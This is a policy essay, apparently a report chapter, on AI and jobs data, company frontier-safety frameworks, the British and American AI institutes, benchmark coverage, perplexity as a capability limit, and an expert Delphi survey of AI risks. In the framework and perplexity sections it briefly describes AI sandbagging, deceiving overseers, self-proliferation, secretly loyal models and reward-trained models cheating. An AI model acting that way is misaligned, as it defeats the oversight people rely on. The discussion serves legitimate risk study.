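The Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole economy. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in exposed occupations should shrink. That share hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and people from exposed occupations did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. The researchers say their method could miss small effects but would detect widespread disruption. The lab's update of 14 October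 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Stanford and Yale results are compatible, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a test built to detect severe disruption across the whole workforce can reveal little about them.

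It is harder to explain why these young people don't show up more clearly in unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the national household survey to study the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI in workplaces to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

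Part of the answer may be that young people who couldn't get jobs as programmers or customer-service staff took other work. The ADP data fit this, since employment among young people grew in the less exposed occupations. The loss to someone who wanted to be a software developer but now works in a warehouse will not show up in layoff reports or the unemployment rate.

Federal Reserve economists have also found the effect in hiring, but they disagree about who is affected. In January 2026 the Dallas Fed linked AI exposure to falling employment only among the young, and traced the fall to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Cleveland Fed, reports that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, again especially among the young, because people take longer to find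 new jobs. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that job-finding has fallen most among people with stable employment histories, and more in exposed occupations. If that pattern is due to AI, established workers are affected as well as beginners. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that exposed workers switch employers less than before but change what they do within their jobs more.

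In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million, the largest recent figure, deserves the most caution because it depends on how long the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall.

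*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market so far, and noted that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. That is a fair reading of data that mostly end in the middle of 2026. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to judge his forecast. He seems to have been right that entry-level workers would be affected first. The 11% fall among young workers in exposed occupations is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, but the economists who found it also found that the gap was growing.

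### Why hearings but not definitions

Amodei was the public face of both the biological warning and the jobs warning. An executive order on dual-use models came three months after he testified about biological weapons. Eighteen months after his forecast about jobs, Congress had not passed a bill to count the losses. Part of that difference is due to the change of president and part to the kind of harm.

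The state laws on frontier models do not count reduced hiring as a catastrophe. Everyone agrees that something has gone wrong when someone uses a model to make a pathogen, but if an accounting firm hires five trainees instead of ten because it uses a model, nobody has broken a law and the model has worked as advertised. A definition of catastrophe that included this would have to treat a successful product as the hazard.

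Job loss suits a hearing for some of the same reasons. Every senator represents workers, witnesses can describe losing a job without a security clearance, and each party can propose its own remedy. In the week of the Sanders report, its parent committee, which handles labour and health, held a hearing on AI. The Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, talked there about training Americans to stay competitive, according to the CHRO Association. The federal frontier bills would give powers to the Commerce Department, while the reports Warner and Hawley propose would go to the Labor Department, so each subject has its own officials and experts.

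The lack of a required test before release is harder to explain, because developers already test whether models can do professional work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. Developers present such scores as progress, but a regulator could in principle treat them as a warning, much as it treats the results of a biological uplift test.

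The scores would be a poor guide to job loss, though. The Yale researchers compared the occupations in which AI could be useful with those in which people were using Anthropic's Claude, and found little correlation. Liability and privacy rules slow adoption by lawyers and doctors, and radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, although AI can outperform them at some of their work. One person with a dangerous model might cause a pandemic, but a labour shock requires decisions by thousands of employers, which no laboratory can observe before it launches a model.

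So economists track what happens afterwards. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts requests to Claude by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. In the data the Yale researchers discuss, about half of chatbot use helped people with their work, while 77% of the tasks businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were automation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP publish a monthly dashboard that tracks employment by age and exposure.

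These indices are useful, and the Stanford finding about automation depends on Anthropic's index. But each company decides what to publish. When the Yale researchers wrote, OpenAI had released only summary statistics, and they asked OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for fuller data. The indices also lack the main feature of a safety framework, a threshold that triggers a required response. If the gap for young workers grew from 19% to 30%, the dashboard would show the change, but no company would have to act on it.

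### A division of labour, or a way out for developers

Supporters of the separation can argue that a dismissed clerk needs income and a new job, which the people who run unemployment insurance and training schemes are better placed to provide than an inspector of AI models. These remedies also work whatever caused the job loss, which matters because economists still can't say how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) also favours helping workers adapt and retrain over restricting the use of AI. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

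Critics can reply that under this arrangement, the companies that gain from replacing workers have no duty to them. The Senate staff quote the start-up Mechanize, which calls its potential market "absurdly large" and measures it by workers' total income. If an AI company's revenue comes partly from wages that employers no longer pay, and public funds cover the cost of unemployment, the company has little reason to slow down or even to estimate the damage.

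This is a good argument for making developers pay, but a weaker one for putting job loss into catastrophic-risk law. Blocking a model because it is good at bookkeeping would also deny people its benefits, and courts would spend years deciding what caused each lost job. A tax on windfall gains from AI, like the one Shah wants, could make the companies pay without proof of what caused the losses. Developers could also be required to publish usage data in a standard form, which would cost them little.

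The case for leaving labour shocks out of catastrophic-risk rules depends on other policies addressing them, and few such policies are in force in the United States. The federal reporting bill has not become law. Since 2025 New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. In May 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for possible disruption by AI, but such an order directs state agencies and does not limit what developers release.

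Unions have obtained firmer commitments. According to the Senate staff, dockworkers on both American coasts have contracts with protections against replacement by automation. Quality-assurance workers at ZeniMax, a video-game company that Microsoft owns, won an agreement that commits the company to using AI in ways that support their work. Their negotiators knew in detail which tasks a machine might take over, the kind of knowledge that accounts for the difference between the 9% and 47% estimates. But such contracts bind employers, not the companies that build the models, and only about 10% of American workers belong to a union.

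## What gets tested: company frameworks and government institutes

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test a model for before release. The tests that can delay a release concern weapons, cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research or resist control. Researchers outside the companies test for false statements and bias far more often than for anything catastrophic. The standard threat scenarios have therefore narrowed the tests that can delay a release, but not testing as a whole.

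### The nine capabilities of 2023

In May 2023, two months before the white paper that defined "frontier AI", Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine capabilities for developers to look for:

- offensive cyber skills
- deceiving people
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- obtaining or building weapons
- planning over long periods
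- building AI systems
- situational awareness, such as telling a test from real use
- self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment and pays for computing power to run other AI systems

Developers could already test models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but very few tests addressed disasters with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" aimed to fill that gap. Its rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a user or the model itself intended to cause it.

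Shevlane and colleagues left out two kinds of risk. The first is the risk from models that do important tasks badly, which ordinary accuracy tests can detect. The second is structural risk, which depends on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They argued that testing a model reveals less about structural risk because much of the cause lies outside the model. Their reasoning is sound, but the omission fits poorly with their own definition of extreme risk, which included war between states and the widespread disempowerment of the public. Either could result from structural causes, so a developer could run every test on their list and still miss the risk.

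Of the 21 authors, 13 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, a much larger share than on the July white paper. Two others, Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, later helped write the EU code. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Paul Christiano, then at a non-profit, became head of AI safety at the American one. These careers help explain why companies and governments test for similar things, though governments had few other experts to choose from.

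### What four companies track

The table compares the frameworks that four developers wrote for their own use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025 and Meta's from February 2025.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
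|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | In version 2; weapons thresholds since February 2026 refer to chemical and biological weapons | Research only since April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in version 2.2; in a separate legal document since December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, as its own category since April 2025 | Yes | No |
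| Models that resist or deceive their overseers | Yes | Research only | Yes, since February 2025 | No |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 | No |

Only biological and chemical weapons appear in all four frameworks, and only Google DeepMind's includes manipulation. Most of the nine capabilities from 2023 still appear in some form. For example, OpenAI researches long-range autonomy, models that copy themselves, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Political strategy has no close counterpart in any of the frameworks.

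In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 version has five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable and severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

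Each criterion is reasonable, but together they favour the standard scenarios. The measurability criterion works much like the "established practice" criterion in the EU code's second draft. Requiring harm to be immediate or irremediable would exclude most labour shocks, which people feel gradually and governments can mitigate. Ordinary fraud would usually fail the "net new" criterion, although AI may make it far more common.

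OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where content came from, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations.

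Zvi Mowshowitz's objection, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, starts from the first version of OpenAI's framework, which reserved its highest level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. He accepts that persuasion also needs a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. A model at that level could presumably also persuade the people who were supposed to organise the response. This is a good argument for keeping the highest threshold, but a weaker one for holding back models that are only somewhat persuasive.

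Persuasion can be measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. A short conversation could shift people's political opinions by several percentage points, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Shifts of this size are far below OpenAI's old threshold, though they could matter in a close election. Several of the researchers worked for the British institute.

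### How the law changed the lists

Thirteen months after it dropped persuasion, OpenAI published a second framework that covers CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices match new legal requirements, while the older framework remains the foundation. The four categories are those of the EU code, and part of the definition of loss of control comes almost word for word from California's SB 53. GovAI, a British research centre, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks had themselves served as a foundation for these laws.

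The law put manipulation back on the list of risks but did not lead to a test for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers of rising danger for each of the other three categories but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on who uses a model and how, but it leaves no fixed threshold for judging a manipulative model before people start using it.

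The company also now has two definitions of catastrophe. The legal framework uses California's threshold, while the older framework keeps a much higher one. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the legal framework but not under the older one.

### What a place on the list brings

Tracking a risk can change how a company handles a product. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any tracked category, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new model called Astra was close to that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's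 first model to reach the level. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it needed stronger safeguards. The framework would not require OpenAI to add similar spending because a model had become more persuasive or more biased.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do if its safeguards fall short. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It instead requires a public roadmap and regular reports on the risk from all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) later clarified in its changelog that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

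A risk can be on the list and still not be tested well. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues, in seven or eight claims, that harm from misaligned models is unlikely. METR reviewed that argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

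### The British and American institutes

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

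That was largely true, except for bias. A year earlier the institute had described its own test in which a model suggested different careers to teenagers depending on their parents' wealth. Under the new remit, the institute gave up that kind of work. Discrimination may belong with Britain's equality and data-protection regulators, but they do not get the early access to models that companies give the institute.

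The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence, and to oppose foreign rules the administration considered burdensome for American companies. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk.

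| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named in the 2025 remit |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes, since February 2025 | Not named |
| Influence on people | Persuasion and emotional reliance | Foreign influence through AI |
| Bias | Excluded | Not named |

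The British institute publishes on a broader range of topics than its new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from two years of tests on biology, chemistry, cyber skills, the strength of companies' safeguards and early signs of loss of control, such as self-replication and sandbagging. The report also covered political persuasion and the use of chatbots for emotional support, which a third of respondents to a British survey had tried.

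The American center has published detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it reported that the company's models were easier to hijack than American ones, complied with far more malicious requests, and repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. The last comparison measures political bias, so the center can test for bias when the government regards it as a foreign threat. Its new remit did not include a similar test of whether American models treat American citizens unequally.

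### Counting what the frameworks leave out

How much company frameworks leave out depends on what auditors expect them to cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four areas of risk. Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four areas the auditors suggested: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Most companies did not explain their omissions.

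Cohere was an exception. It rejected radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considered the research immature and the theories of harm unclear. Its researchers had made a similar case about biological weapons in the sceptical review of 2024. The position is consistent, but it also means the company doesn't have to pay for some expensive tests.

More seriously, every company scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding new areas of risk. A company that tests only for the threats it already expects will have trouble discovering others. The audit covers documents, not practice, so some companies may look for new dangers without having promised to. SaferAI, the organisation behind the audit, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

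But the four suggested areas are close to the standard scenarios, so a framework could get full marks for coverage without mentioning discrimination or jobs. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used a much longer list, the 24 categories that the MIT AI Risk Repository distilled from more than 1,600 risks in the literature. They found that OpenAI prioritized evaluating only some of the risks in three of the 24 categories. Under weapons, for example, the framework did not provide for tests of whether a model could help to develop lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives. Three more categories got research but no systematic evaluation.

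The count of 21 missing categories makes the gap look larger than it is. It gives the rights and welfare of AI systems the same weight as weapons that cause mass harm, and it would change if the list were divided differently. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework does not "demand" evaluation of any risk, partly because it is only a document that OpenAI's chief executive can override. That warning is fair, but nearly all voluntary policies would fail the same test. OpenAI describes the framework as one part of its safety work, and has studied bias and emotional well-being elsewhere.

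*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how bias, privacy, environmental costs, labour practices and similar subjects were covered in 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations made after release, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but they could not find out where the training data came from or what the companies paid content moderators. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures got low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

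The decline coincided with the rise of frameworks for catastrophic risk, which is consistent with those frameworks crowding out other tests. However, companies were also becoming more secretive in general. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers data, computing power and much else, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Competition could explain both declines, and none of these audits can separate its effect from that of crowding out.

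### Public benchmarks have the opposite gap

Matteo Prandi and colleagues found a very different imbalance in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025). They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies in the EU code. In the first version of their paper, 53.7% of the questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods, and 28.9% concerned discriminatory bias. Only 0.4% were relevant to loss of control and 0.8% to cyber offence. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help.

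These results contradict any claim that catastrophic scenarios have taken over AI testing. The exact shares deserve less trust. In a revised version, Prandi and colleagues put unreliable performance in second place instead of bias, which shows how much the results depend on how questions are classified. The count also gives far more weight to a quiz of 10,000 short questions than to an eight-week laboratory trial, which contains no benchmark questions. But both versions show a lack of questions about loss of control.

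Public benchmarks and companies' own tests each miss what the other covers, because different people make them for different purposes. An academic can write thousands of questions with known answers, run them cheaply on any released model and publish everything. This works well for testing factual errors and reasonably well for bias. But publishing a good set of questions about making a pathogen would be dangerous, and testing whether a model can break out of a computer system requires a secure environment and a lot of computing time.

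What gets tested also depends on access. Outsiders mostly test the product that customers use, which may refuse a dangerous request even if the model could fulfil it. For its capability tests, OpenAI uses versions of its models that rarely refuse. A public test may therefore show that the safeguards work, while the company's test shows what the model could do if someone removed them. A company also has to decide whether to release the model, so it concentrates on results that could change that decision.

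Some researchers are trying to fill the gap in public evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts public benchmarks under the EU code's risks and gives models grades, which ranged from B+ to F+ in one comparison. Many of the tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. One rates answers to requests for offensive cyber tools on a scale from flat refusal to complete working code. A model can earn a good grade on such a test by refusing, which is reassuring about the product, but the model could still have a very dangerous ability.

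Companies have also begun to give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring inside the company. This should improve the evidence on loss of control, the subject that public benchmarks cover worst. OpenAI did not announce a similar arrangement for discrimination or labour, and outsiders studying those subjects still have to rely on what the company releases.

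### Armies and the concentration of power

States appear in company frameworks mainly as attackers. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons. None of the four frameworks has a category for a government that buys a model lawfully and uses it to choose targets or watch its citizens. Legislators have mostly left out such uses as well. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

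The usual legal reason for leaving out military uses is that defence and national security have their own institutions and laws, and EU countries especially guard their authority over them. There is also a practical reason. A test can show that a model helps an amateur make a weapon, which almost everyone wants to prevent, but whether accurate targeting is a fault or a selling point depends on which army is judging it. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the target, the orders and the people nearby, and a developer knows none of these before release.

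*The LLM Mirage*, by the Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026), argues that the focus on the largest language models also makes officials look at the wrong systems. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Another small system could be trained on a dataset of Chinese origin that labels the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers. No threshold based on training compute would catch either system. Gupta and Reddie add that exported surveillance tools, which mostly don't use language models, already expose people in Africa, Asia and Latin America to automated policing and political repression.

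One proposal is to regularly test what AI systems of any size can do in a conflict. But its definition of weaponisation is very broad and includes any system able to "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover good logistics software. Governments would also have to permit tests of their own weapons, which they have little reason to do in public.

Concentration of power is missing from the four frameworks for a different reason, which is that it is hard to measure. The EU code requires companies to consider it, but it looks like the kind of structural risk that Shevlane and colleagues set aside, because it depends on laws, markets and armies. It would arguably meet three of OpenAI's criteria, since a small group could plausibly seize a country with AI's help, the harm would be severe, and people might never be able to reverse it.

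Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) show in *AI-Enabled Coups* that part of the danger can be tested. They worry that somebody could train a model to be secretly loyal to a company's leader or a head of state, and then deploy it throughout an army or a civil service. Auditors could look for such loyalties much as they look for other hidden goals. They could also measure a model's skill at political strategy, the one capability on the 2023 list that the frameworks dropped. A company's executives might be among the people such an audit should constrain, so it would make more sense for a government or an independent body to require it, though a government could have the same conflict of interest.

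### Perplexity as a yardstick

At the end of 2026, two leading companies were discussing a limit that would not depend on any particular threat scenario. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the dangers depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

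Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose the model gave the three pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

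The measure is easy to compute and continuous, and people can use it without agreeing on whether pathogens or job losses matter more. Better prediction has also gone along with better general ability, so a limit on the measure might catch dangers that nobody has thought to list. The companies scored worst on such dangers in the SaferAI audit.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He knows the measure well, as first author of a 2020 paper showing that text prediction improves predictably with a model's size, data and computing power.

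His first and third objections are connected. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Tools and teamwork between agents add further abilities that perplexity does not measure. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. It would be unfortunate for the limit to encourage this, because models trained for rewards can learn to cheat to get them.

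Companies usually want to score well on benchmarks, but a limit would also give them a reason to game the test by scoring worse. A developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other skills. Auditors could respond by keeping the passages secret and changing them often, but they would also have to make sure they were testing the same model the company used.

Comparing AI with people is also a problem when the companies set limits. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that could not do most office work. AI passed human ability on this measure years ago, so the companies would have to choose the limits in some other way.

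Perplexity has the same weakness Gupta and Reddie found in training compute, since one number cannot distinguish a dangerous system from a merely capable one. OpenAI's proposal partly accounts for this by letting a company that reached a limit continue once it had shown its safeguards were adequate. But adequacy depends on which dangers the safeguards are supposed to prevent, so companies would still need a list of threats at that point.

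## When wider groups are asked: expert panels and the public

A fairly small network of researchers, officials and company staff drew up the standard list of AI threats, so the list may partly reflect their own interests. One way to check is to ask a larger and more varied group which dangers it would put first. If the group picks the same ones, the list is less likely to be a product of its creators' outlook. If it picks others, the list may still be right, but it would need further justification.

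### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 people who work on AI risk to compare 24 dangers, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. The core team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They took the dangers from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Coggins and colleagues had also used to audit OpenAI's framework.

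They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the researchers show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and panellists can change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to whoever is most senior. Sharing reasons also clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

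The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. For each danger they knew about, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

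A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It could also be a harm that can't be measured in money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table shows the five dangers with the highest average severity.

| Danger | Panellists with expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% range) | With pragmatic measures | Panellists naming it a top-three concern |
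|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Outside the top five |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | Outside the top five |

The order within the table means little, because the ranges overlap and the average severity scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. But weapons and cyberattacks ranked at or near the top on every measure. That supports the people who put them first in 2023, especially since more panellists claimed expertise in discrimination (100) or privacy (106) than in weapons and cyberattacks (84).

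The panel, however, also took seriously some dangers that the standard list leaves out. Power centralisation scored almost as high as weapons, yet none of the four company frameworks has a category for it. Even assuming pragmatic measures, the panel gave five dangers more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Three of these were power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%), all of which California's definition of catastrophe also leaves out. The environmental figure is the least reliable of the three because only 34 panellists claimed expertise in the subject.

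### How the questions shaped the answers

The definitions explain part of the result. The category "dangerous capabilities" includes deception, political strategy, cyber offence and self-proliferation, and contains eight of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. It is defined as abilities that increase a system's "potential to cause mass harm", so specialists are likely to give a high answer when asked whether it could cause mass harm. The panel was largely rating the 2023 list, so the top score is weak evidence that a new group would have come up with the same list. The definition of power centralisation refers only to inequality and an unfair distribution of benefits, which makes its 18% more striking.

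The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of about $13 million per death, which puts a million deaths at about $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. A harm that costs many people a little money can therefore count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. One panellist thought that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from discrimination under $20 billion a year. Five years of losses at that level would total $100 billion, so whether discrimination counted as a catastrophe could depend on whether panellists added up the years.

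Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the dangers were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the dangers are probably correlated. The individual figures still look high.

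The makeup of the panel may partly explain this. The researchers invited people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, let participants nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and accepted volunteers through a public form. Panellists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. People who study AI risk for a living and agree to a long survey about it probably worry more than other experts do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did.

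This bias could distort the ranking if it was stronger for some dangers than for others. Different people rated different dangers, so weapons could rank above privacy simply because weapons specialists are more anxious than privacy specialists. The question about top-three concerns avoids this problem because every panellist chose from the whole list. On that question, overreliance on AI ranked eighth instead of twentieth, while weapons stayed at the top.

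The panel spanned 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region lived in Europe or North America, while three lived in Latin America or the Caribbean and two in Africa. Only nine panelists worked for frontier AI companies, so the results do not simply reflect the industry's view. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

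MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues from the figures for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The panel thought users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI's harms, and developers and governments were most responsible for preventing them. But the panel did not include the general public, so its judgments are a better guide to how likely a harm is than to how much it matters to the people who would suffer it.

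### Two scientific bodies and a summit

Governments have a formal role in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they agreed on at Bletchley. According to the British government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, it commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and the text should acknowledge disagreements between experts and can record dissenting views. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) assembled a writing team of more than 30 people with full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The published list of countries does not include the United States. Companies and civil-society groups also commented on drafts.

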